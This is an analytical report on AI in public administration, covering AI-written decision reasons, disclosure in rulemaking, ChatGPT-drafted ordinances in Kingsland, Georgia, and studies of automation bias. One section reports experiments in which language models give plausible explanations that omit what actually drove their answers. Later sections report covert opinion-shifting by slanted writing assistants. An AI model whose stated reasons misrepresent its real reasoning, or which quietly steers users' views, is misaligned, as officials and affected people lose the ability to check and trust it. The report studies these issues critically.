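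The difference between these rulings and the Canadian ones is partly reasonable. If the agency tells Marta that her March income was too high, she can check her payslips without knowing whether software found the figure. If it tells her that her claim carries a high risk of understated income, the score is the reason for the decision, and she can't answer it without knowing how the model works. But the distinction fails when the method leaves something out. If the agency's letter accurately describes a one-page summary that omitted the payslip covering five weeks, Marta won't learn of the omission.

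### Stated reasons and actual reasons

American law clearly bars an agency from defending a decision in court with reasons it did not act on. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, refused to let them benefit because it believed that earlier court rulings forbade it. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not, and it refused to uphold the order on other grounds the SEC might have used, because a court must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked. The SEC reached the same result again with new reasons, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it. The *Chenery* rule therefore requires an agency to reconsider its decision but does not guarantee a better outcome for the people affected.

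English and Canadian courts are also reluctant to accept reasons given after a decision. In *Ermakov* (1995), England's Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council replace its original reasons for a homelessness decision with quite different ones in a later statement to the court. The judges held that evidence may clarify the original reasons but should not normally contradict them. In *Bista* (2026), Canada's Federal Court sent a study permit case back because the government's lawyers could not supply reasoning the visa officer had left out, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*.

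These rules work by comparing the date of the reasons with the date of the decision. A lawyer's argument at trial comes after the decision letter, so the delay is obvious. When an officer decides first and then asks a model for reasons, those reasons also come after the decision, but they appear in the letter, so the applicant and the court cannot tell from it that they were added later.

A court could look behind the letter by questioning the official, but judges are reluctant to do that. In the last of the *Morgan* cases (1941), a trial court had let lawyers question the US Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the evidence and what he had discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, and compared it to interrogating a judge about a judgment. Later rulings allow an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department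 of Commerce v. New York* (2019), for example, the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

McMahon relied on that ruling when the government gave her an incomplete record of the humanities grants. It first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. She ordered it to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more, including material on the use of ChatGPT. Prompts and outputs can therefore become evidence of why an official made a decision. But the grantees got this material only by suing and persuading a judge that the first set of documents was inadequate, which most people refused a benefit or permit can't do.

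The Quebec ruling may offer a shorter route to disclosure. In *You Couldn't Make it Up*, published on Administrative Law Matters, Daly reads it as a guide for other courts. On his reading, if invented sources or other signs of AI appear in a decision, a court may require the decision-maker to explain how they used the model and to hand over the prompts. This would be a considerable exception to the secrecy of deliberation, but it would still depend on the model making a mistake that somebody notices.

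### Who decided?

When a law gives a power to one official, that official must usually exercise it personally. The first *Morgan* ruling, in 1936, concerned the Secretary of Agriculture's order setting what livestock dealers in Kansas City could charge. The dealers alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it interpreted "hear" broadly. Staff may take, sift and analyse the evidence, provided the person who decides then considers it.

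Canadian courts ask much the same about software. Law360 Canada concludes from the Chinook cases that the critical question is whether a human officer ultimately exercised the power to decide. That question is sensible, but a signature is poor evidence that the officer did so. McMahon found that McDonald had not decided any of the terminations, even though his name was on every letter.

The Australian case of *Pintarich* (2018) shows that requiring a human decision can also protect the government. A tax official entered some details into a template, and software produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his tax debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the rest of the interest. The Full Federal Court agreed by two votes to one, because a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching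 a conclusion as well as some outward sign of it, and the official had never considered the interest.

The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought this was unfair to people who rely on official letters, and out of date when agencies automate so much of their work. He has a good point, because if a refusal that no human considered were not a decision, Marta would still not get her benefit but might have nothing to appeal against. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. In New Zealand, the Court of Appeal recently ruled on an automated system that had produced inaccurate criminal history reports. A lawyer interviewed for NBR's *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says* argues that the ruling suggests people can challenge AI-driven government decisions in court.

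Judges have insisted that officials can't shift responsibility to AI. The US government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the choice of grants. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and noted that the government had not identified any case in which Fox disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and spared the grant. In England, prosecutors filed fictitious authorities, probably from generative AI, in an extradition appeal. In response, the Administrative Court emphasised that responsibility for decisions can't be delegated, according to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk*.

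An agency is therefore responsible for whatever its model produces, but this does not show that an authorised person made the decision. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies use a language model only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review its work. Nobody could properly review DOGE's 120-character answers without opening the grant applications, and Fox's colleague testified that they had not done so.

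### A ten-minute refusal

Suppose Nadia applies for a permit to put six tables on the pavement outside her café. She promises to take them in at nine each evening because of the neighbours. An officer looks at her plan for ten minutes and decides to refuse because he thinks the pavement is too narrow. He gives a language model the application and the council's policy and asks for a refusal letter. It writes two pages on wheelchair access, crowding and noise, and explains that taking the tables in at nine would not sufficiently protect the neighbours. The officer skims the letter and signs it.

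The letter would probably pass the *Porter* test, since it is clear and covers the main issues. It might also pass *Vavilov*, because it responds to Nadia's best argument. It cites no invented cases, so it gives a court no reason to ask for the prompt. Yet the officer never thought about noise. The officer's real objection was the width of the pavement, which Nadia could have met by giving up two tables. Instead, she may spend her savings on a noise survey for the appeal.

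An applicant might notice from the timing that something is wrong. Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about refusal reasons that had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. That raises a fair suspicion, but a clerk may think for a long time and then enter the decision and its reasons together. The immigration department also insists that AI makes no final decisions.

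A defender of the officer can point out that officials have long signed other people's words. Ministers sign letters that civil servants draft, and caseworkers choose paragraphs from a template. In *Vavilov*, the official's own letter contained little analysis, so the courts treated a junior analyst's report as her reasons. On this view, reasons are a public justification that the agency must be ready to defend, not a record of what the official was thinking. If the officer read the two pages and agreed with them, they became his reasons, and Nadia has a fuller answer than the three lines he would have written. Daly has argued that generative AI could make official reasons more intelligible and better justified than those an unaided person would write, though he also warns that a lazy decision-maker might let the AI make the decision.

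The comparison with staff is only partly convincing. An analyst who drafts a refusal has normally read the file and can tell the officer that the case for refusing is weak. A model can do this too if someone asks it to, but this officer asked only for a refusal. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that DOGE wanted them. Templates are also recognizable, so a reader knows not to take a standard paragraph as evidence of individual attention. Two pages about Nadia's own closing time suggest that somebody considered it. Until recently that was a fairly safe inference, because a person had to put real effort into writing them.

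The better test is whether the officer had the grounds before the model wrote them up, not who typed the words. If he had noted "pavement 1.9 metres wide, policy requires 2" and the model had turned this into a polite letter, little would be wrong. In Nadia's case, the problem is that the model contributed the grounds on noise. An agency could show which of these happened by keeping the officer's note, the prompt and the draft. A court that receives only the final letter can't tell whether the officer did the reasoning.

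### Do a model's explanations match its reasoning?

The officer might instead have asked the model whether to refuse, followed its advice and sent Nadia its explanation. Experiments suggest that it is unsafe to assume such an explanation gives the true reasons for the model's recommendation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of the 426 explanations supporting such biased answers that the researchers read, only one mentioned the pattern. In a related test on social stereotypes, models gave stereotyped answers and justified them with details from the question. This result is more worrying for an agency, because a decision letter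 could rest on a prejudice and cite only neutral facts.

Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking each question twice, once with a hint to the answer in the prompt. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

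Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may not hold for the ones that agencies use now. The researchers also planted the influences, and an ordinary permit application may contain nothing similar. But the experiments show that a clear and sensible explanation is not in itself evidence of how a model reached its answer.

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and none of them gave its position as a reason. The law has never required officials to have perfect insight into their own minds, and it would be odd to hold software to that standard.

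An agency can, however, check a model's stated reasons by changing one detail and running it again, which it can't do with a caseworker. If the letter gives noise as the reason, but the model still recommends refusal when the application is changed so that the tables come in at six, noise was probably not the real reason. Nadia can't run that test herself, and she won't know to ask for it unless the council tells her that a model recommended the refusal.

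## Must agencies disclose AI used to write rules and policies?

Nadia can appeal against the letter about her café tables because the council addressed it to her. But the council's policy on pavement width applies to every café in town, and nobody receives a letter explaining how officials wrote it. In the United States, the main safeguard for general rules is a procedure that lets the public criticise a federal rule before it takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets out this procedure, does not mention AI, so lawyers who want disclosure rely on older duties to reveal the evidence for a rule and explain the methods used. Their argument is strong when an AI system's output is part of the evidence, but weak when officials have only used AI to polish the wording.

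A federal agency normally begins rulemaking by publishing a proposed rule with an explanation, called a preamble. Anyone can then send comments. The agency must consider them, respond to the significant ones and explain its final rule. If someone sues, a court can set the rule aside as arbitrary and capricious, meaning unreasonable or not reasonably explained.

### AI at each stage of rule-making

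Some agencies have used AI to look for problems that might need a rule. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration began using it to search reports of bad reactions to medicines for links that nobody had noticed, according to *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo by Skerry (2026) for the campaign group Public Citizen.

Under the second Trump administration, the focus has shifted to finding rules to repeal. DOGE, the cost-cutting body, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. In August 2025, DOGE associates at the housing department were still developing SweetREX, a tool that looks for parts of regulations that no statute requires and speeds up the process of changing them. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify rules for repeal and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*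 (2026), an essay on a Harvard law journal's website.

SweetREX's test involves a policy choice. Congress often tells an agency to make something safe and lets the agency decide the details, so a safety rule can be useful even if no statute specifically requires it. Someone commenting on a proposed repeal would want to know that the agency had used this kind of test to find the rule.

The Department of Transportation, whose rules cover the safety of roads and aircraft, plans to use Google's Gemini to draft rules. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted drafts sent within 30 days to the White House office that reviews regulations. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said. One employee expected that the staff who now write rules would only proofread them.

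DOGE's proposal went further, promising to save 93% of the hours people spend on the work and allowing 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. They work for Governing for Impact, a legal policy group that has criticised these plans. In February 2026 they wrote that repeals had not come in the large numbers expected, and that rule-making with so little human review might be unrealistic. The figures therefore show what DOGE's staff wanted, not how agencies write rules now.

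There is less evidence that agencies use AI to analyze costs and benefits. The AI entrepreneur John Nay and Troy Paredes, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argue that AI could compare more variables and assumptions than people can. Skerry, who reports their argument, doubts that the results would be accurate enough to survive in court. Her memo includes proposals for using AI at this stage but no example of an agency that has done so.

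The best-documented use of AI in rulemaking is sorting public comments. The Environmental Protection Agency has announced plans to use AI to sort comments into categories, with human supervision throughout. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

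An agency can also use a language model to draft its replies to comments. The National Student Legal Defense Network, which has sued for records, believes that the Department of Education used AI to review and respond to comments. DOGE's proposal allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, or under seven minutes for 40,000 comments.

### The argument for disclosure

People can't usefully criticise evidence they have not seen. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to rules, applied this principle in *Portland Cement* (1973), a case about pollution limits for cement plants. The EPA had relied on tests without releasing the details in time for companies to comment. The court held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. Later rulings require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind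 a proposal.

The same court has applied similar reasoning to computer models. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), it allowed the EPA to use a complex model of the electricity industry when setting limits for power plants. But the agency had to disclose the model's assumptions and data, take comments on them and admit uncertainty. Responsibility for the policy had to stay "with the agency rather than the computer".

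In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association* (2007), the court enforced the duty against the truck safety regulator. The agency wanted to let truckers drive 11 hours a day instead of 10 and justified this partly with a model of crash risk. It did not reveal how the model worked until it was too late for the public to comment. The court set aside the longer limit.

An agency must also explain its final decision. The leading case is *State Farm* (1983), in which the government had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could easily detach, so officials concluded that the requirement would do little good. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because they had not considered requiring airbags alone. It listed four typical errors:

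- relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider
- ignoring an important part of the problem
- giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence
- giving an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise

Ascher and Lewis argue that language models are prone to the same errors. A model may overlook evidence in a very long file, or a badly written prompt may cause it to miss something important. If it invents a source, the agency's explanation may have no evidence to support it. Since *State Farm* was about a repeal, agencies that use AI to repeal rules must meet the standard too.

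On this basis, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable. An agency could hardly do this without disclosing that it used AI.

The duty to disclose evidence before the comment period ends has a weaker legal basis than the duty to explain the final rule. The APA requires a notice to describe the proposal or the issues involved, but does not mention the underlying data. In *American Radio Relay League* (2008), Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, criticised this disclosure duty, known as the *Portland Cement* doctrine, as inconsistent with the statute's text. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts should not add procedures that the Act does not require. If the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine, agencies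 would still have to defend their methods in court, but the public might learn about those methods too late to comment.

### Language models and computer models

Suppose a US agency writes the regulation on irregular earnings behind Marta's refusal. It asks a language model to read 5,000 old claims and estimate what share of claimants understated their income. The model estimates 12%, and the agency cites this figure to justify tighter checks. This case is very similar to that of the crash-risk model. Critics would need to know what counted as understatement, how the agency worded the prompt and how often human checkers agreed with the model. If the model had treated five-week payslips as four-week ones, many of the claimants in that 12% could have reported their income correctly.

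Suppose officials did the analysis and wrote the preamble themselves, then asked an AI model to shorten it. The evidence and reasons would be the same, and a critic could challenge them without knowing about the editing. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher concedes that the APA may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI.

Most uses fall somewhere between these two:

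| Use of AI | What critics would need | Case for disclosure under existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a cost or rate | The data, instructions and error checks | Strong, because the estimate is evidence for the rule |
| Choosing rules to repeal | The test used and the results | Fairly strong if the agency cites the results as a reason; weaker if it makes a separate case for each repeal |
| Finding studies | The studies that the agency relies on | Weak if officials read and cite the studies, since commenters can check them and send in others |
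| Sorting or summarising comments | The categories, instructions and error checks | Moderate, but mostly a matter for court, because the comment period is usually over |
| Drafting the reasons | Evidence that officials considered the issues | Disputed |
| Editing prose | Usually nothing | Weak |

Language models are also harder to explain than the models in the older cases, because they have no list of assumptions for a critic to change and may give different answers to the same question. An agency can still disclose the version, the prompts, the outputs and the results of its own checks. These records would often be enough to test whether an answer was right, though they would not show how the model reached it.

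An agency could reply that a language model is more like a junior employee than a computer model. Agencies don't normally tell the public which employee summarised a study or wrote the first draft. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* also compares language models to law clerks and junior lawyers, but uses the comparison to argue for close supervision. It advises agencies not to use a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court ruling, but checking that the rule fits every relevant ruling would be much harder.

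Summaries of comments are a difficult case because the only sure way to check them may be to read all the comments. Suppose a cleaners' union writes that the proposed regulation will overstate people's income in any month when an employer pays them for five weeks. A tool might correctly label this comment "opposed" and group it with 9,000 others. But the agency has to respond to the union's point, not just count comments for and against, and officials who see only the total may never learn of it.

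Checking a random sample of comments would probably not solve this problem. If 200 of 40,000 comments raised points that needed an answer, a sample of 400 would contain about two of them, so the tool could miss many important comments and still do well on the check. The Harvard essay suggests two better tests. An agency could run the tool on comments from past rules and compare the results with its own earlier analysis. It could also check the summaries against a set of comments that staff have independently judged significant.

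Comparing an AI model to staff who summarize public comments doesn't remove the legal risk of relying on its summaries. Ascher and Lewis quote an appeals court's ruling that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail in their duty to consider comments. It would be odd to hold AI-written summaries to a lower standard.

### Eleven questions for one agency

In 2025 Governing for Impact tested the argument by sending questions to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service. OPM had proposed a rule that would let the government move career officials who influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, where agencies could dismiss them more easily. OPM expects the rule to affect about 50,000 positions.

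As Ascher reports, the group's comment asked:

- whether OPM had used AI in the rule-making, and how
- which product it had used and how it had selected it
- how it had procured the product
- whether anyone had fine-tuned the product, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose
- what data the product had been trained on
- what prompts or other inputs OPM had used
- what outputs the product had given
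- how staff had used the outputs
- how staff had checked them
- how OPM had complied with data security and privacy requirements
- whether people outside the agency had developed, modified, provided or used AI for the rule

The questions about prompts, outputs and checks would most help someone trying to find an error. OPM might not have been able to answer the question about training data, because AI companies often keep it secret. Ascher argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosing its use of AI, even if the law doesn't require the disclosure itself.

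The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), in February 2026. Its digest of comments doesn't answer the eleven questions. OPM received 40,500 comments, of which about 94% opposed the rule, 5% supported it and 1% were neutral or mixed. The digest doesn't identify who or what sorted the comments, which could have been staff, contractors or a tool like the CDC's. It states that OPM left several comments unaddressed because they were out of scope, vague or incomplete, but it doesn't identify them, so a reader can't tell whether the questions about AI were among them.

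### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

In August 2026 a court ruled on a government policy that appeared to rest on AI-generated citations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awards grants to reduce teenage pregnancy. By law, three-quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. In June 2026 HHS published new terms requiring applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later, it cancelled nearly all the existing grants.

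Two counties and two non-profits sued. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the new policy was likely arbitrary and capricious. He temporarily stopped HHS from applying it, including through the new grant terms. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to.

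Cooper noted that the terms cited public health studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He quoted a declaration the plaintiffs filed about seven cited articles. According to the declaration, two appeared to be invented, and three others were not in the journals named, although articles with similar titles had been published elsewhere. Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI.

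The false citations were only a small part of the case. Cooper found the policy likely unlawful for several broader reasons:

- Vague terms. HHS barred grantees from "normalizing" sexual activity among minors but didn't define this, so they could not tell what they were allowed to teach.
- Missing support. HHS required abstinence education without addressing evidence that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective. It required body literacy while acknowledging that there were almost no national standards for teaching it.
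- An unexplained change. HHS abandoned earlier policies, such as five-year grants and an expert review of evidence, without properly acknowledging the change or giving reasons.

The government's lawyers tried to soften the terms at the hearing, but Cooper, following the *Chenery* rule, refused to consider explanations that HHS itself had not given. The lawyers had also offered little defence of the policy's merits. Cooper's findings are preliminary and could change when he sees the full record.

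The ruling was not based on a failure to disclose AI. A note saying "AI helped to prepare this document" would not have provided the missing evidence, and the citations would have been just as bad if an employee had invented them. If all seven articles had been real and relevant, HHS would have had a stronger case for body literacy, but the vague terms and unexplained changes would have remained. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), is misleading because the injunction blocked the policy and did not restrict the department's use of AI.

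The case still shows how a court can deal with AI errors under existing law. The judge could consider whether the evidence supported the policy without establishing who or what had written the citations. But this approach gives an agency little reason to disclose its use of AI when the AI cites real studies and leaves out inconvenient ones.

HHS had faced similar criticism over its May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on Americans' health. According to Techdirt, the report cited studies nobody could find and misdescribed others. Many people suspected that AI was used, but Techdirt presents this as speculation. The report was a non-binding policy document, and such documents usually skip public comment and are harder to challenge in court.

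### How much should agencies disclose?

Public Citizen takes the strictest position, opposing AI at every stage of rule-making. Because agencies already use it, Skerry asks them to disclose when, how and which AI they use, and to clearly label every document that AI produced in whole or in part. Her proposal would go well beyond existing law and might cover a preamble that a model only shortened. Common Dreams reported that Public Citizen represented the plaintiffs in the *Hennepin County* case, so the group has an interest in it.

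Skerry argues that checking an AI-written record and looking for omissions would probably take longer than having experts prepare it. This may be true of a summary of 40,000 comments, but it is less plausible for a list of ten legal citations. She also compares language models to predictive text on a phone, which is a poor guide to what current models can do. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on that comparison, because even an excellent model could follow a prompt to ignore one group's objections.

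Governing for Impact asks for less. Ascher and Lewis accept that agencies may use AI, but argue that officials must do some of the reasoning and give real consideration to comments. They call this a minimum and leave open how it applies to more modest uses. Tara Aida, another lawyer Skerry quotes, explains why such a minimum may now be necessary. The APA treats written explanations as a sign that officials have thought about a problem, but language models now make it possible to read, summarise and draft with little effort.

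Supporters of AI emphasise that it could improve regulation. Nay and Paredes argue that it could make regulators more effective, show how existing rules work in practice and reduce the cost of complying with them. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE's former general counsel has written that even an agency making full use of AI will still have plenty of work for its own lawyers and policy staff. Governing for Impact largely agrees. The harder question is whether an agency should have to show the public that its experts did the work.

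At a panel in July 2026, Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by category. Language-processing tools now do this quickly and fairly effectively, he said, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. This precedent is a good reason not to treat every sorting tool as a scandal. But the contractors' categories also affected what officials read, so the older practice may have deserved more disclosure too.

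Another speaker, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that officials could tell a tool to ignore any comment that mentioned race or gender. He gave no example of an agency doing this. If one did, publishing the prompt would reveal it, but a label stating that AI had helped sort the comments would not.

Congress already requires agencies to list their uses of AI in public inventories, but an entry for a comment-sorting tool does not have to list the rules the agency used it on. The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act (H.R. 67), a bill pending in May 2026, would promote AI in reviews of existing regulations and add it to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments. Skerry, who opposes the bill, mentions no provision requiring an agency to disclose AI use in a particular rule-making.

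The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft new laws and amend existing ones. Britain's register covers tools that summarise consultation responses, but generally not those that draft policy papers.

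## What are the risks of hidden AI influence on policy, and how does it come to light?

The city council of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, has passed several ordinances that ChatGPT largely wrote, and nobody told the councillors before they voted. Steven Hsieh's investigation for Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), made this public in November. Hsieh had asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions they had used in making laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent the entire history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

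In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another Georgia county's proposed rules for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland, which it did in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final ordinance, including its standards for water, noise and generator testing. The council passed it 3–0 in March, after one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together. According to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), the ordinance restricted large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, although Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone. It also let the city manager waive a requirement on cooling systems.

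The city had not held a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this decision may not have needed one. He learned of the omission in April, at a meeting with a river conservation group, and later that day asked ChatGPT to reword an email to the group so that it did not sound "like we broke the law". By May, Spell had apologised in a public notice and the city was considering suspending the ordinance for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

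ChatGPT also proposed rules that Spell had not asked for. In October 2025 he requested an ordinance on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through pipes. ChatGPT wrote a draft, then offered to turn it into a full ordinance, add a resolution on fees and write a guide for staff and customers. Spell replied "yes" each time. The session took about three minutes, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of the investigation, adds that from April 2025 ChatGPT ended more than half of its replies to Spell by suggesting a next step. OpenAI presumably made this change to make the product more helpful, but it may have led Kingsland to adopt more rules than it otherwise would have.

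Spell told Hsieh that people review every ordinance and that ChatGPT does not run the city. He said that if ChatGPT produces a document that needs no editing, the city uses it as it is. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) treats the very short sessions as evidence that this oversight failed. That is weak evidence, because Spell or his staff could have read the text carefully after closing the chat. The mistakes left in the text are better evidence. Someone who knew the zoning code would probably have noticed a zone that doesn't exist. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual fee in the backflow package should have been a one-time charge.

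When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that he would have to ask GPT where they came from. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymakers, requires a named person to be able to answer for any work a model contributed to. Spell was that person in Kingsland, but he could not always answer questions about the resolutions.

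ChatGPT filled gaps that Spell had left, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it pushed Kingsland's policies in a consistent direction. A consistent push is the larger worry about hidden AI influence. Researchers have observed parts of it in experiments, but other parts are still hypothetical.

### Writing with an opinionated model

A person who writes with AI suggestions can end up closer to the model's opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant's model, GPT-3, to argue that social media is good for society, and for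 the other half, to argue that it is bad.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the opposite direction. In a survey of all participants afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. On the full answer scale, each assistant moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect for one short writing task.

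Laziness explains only part of this. Participants took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the model, and the effect on their writing was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced when they matched their own views, and 30% did when the suggestions opposed them.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about government. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant, chose a topic on which few people have fixed views, and asked participants for their opinions minutes after they wrote. No participant wrote a real policy, and an official who has worked on benefit rules for ten years may be harder to persuade.

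In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, on several political and social issues such as the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The assistant influenced people more than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, so part of the effect comes from working the ideas into one's own writing. But the attitudes of people who used none of the suggested text shifted too, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

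In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen, and by analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then focused on judging the suggestion, and often developed its idea. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had directly accepted. Part of this link may reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, since it was continuing what each person had already begun to write.

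Hidden AI influence could matter most early in policymaking, when an official is deciding which issues to consider. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes an employee of Everett, Washington, who uploaded a draft tenant protection ordinance and asked which policy questions the city should consider. An official can check a list like that for mistakes but may not notice what it leaves out.

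### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants, before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the assistant's influence.

Warnings have worked better in other experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified items with the help of a faulty AI model. In two of the three experiments, people who received a warning made fewer errors and followed the biased advice less. In the third, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions, but it made them less likely to repeat the error later when they worked alone.

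Warnings about political bias can also reduce AI's influence, but perhaps too much. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so the warning made people less receptive to what was probably good information. An agency that puts a general warning on AI-assisted advice may make its officials more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors.

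### Automation bias among officials

Experiments on whether officials defer too much to machines have produced mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In two experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, however, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. In a third experiment, conducted soon after the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor this selective pattern.

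In *'Just like I thought'*, researchers showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the advice that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

The strongest evidence from real cases is fairly encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which some child protection workers in the United States could see an algorithm's prediction when they decided which reports to investigate. With the algorithm, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not mechanically follow the predictions. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

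Training may explain some of the variation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US military academy West Point changed their answers in response to advice only about half as often as the general public. The cadets paid attention to how confident the advice was, rather than to whether it came from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers suggest that the cadets' training could be the reason but did not test this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

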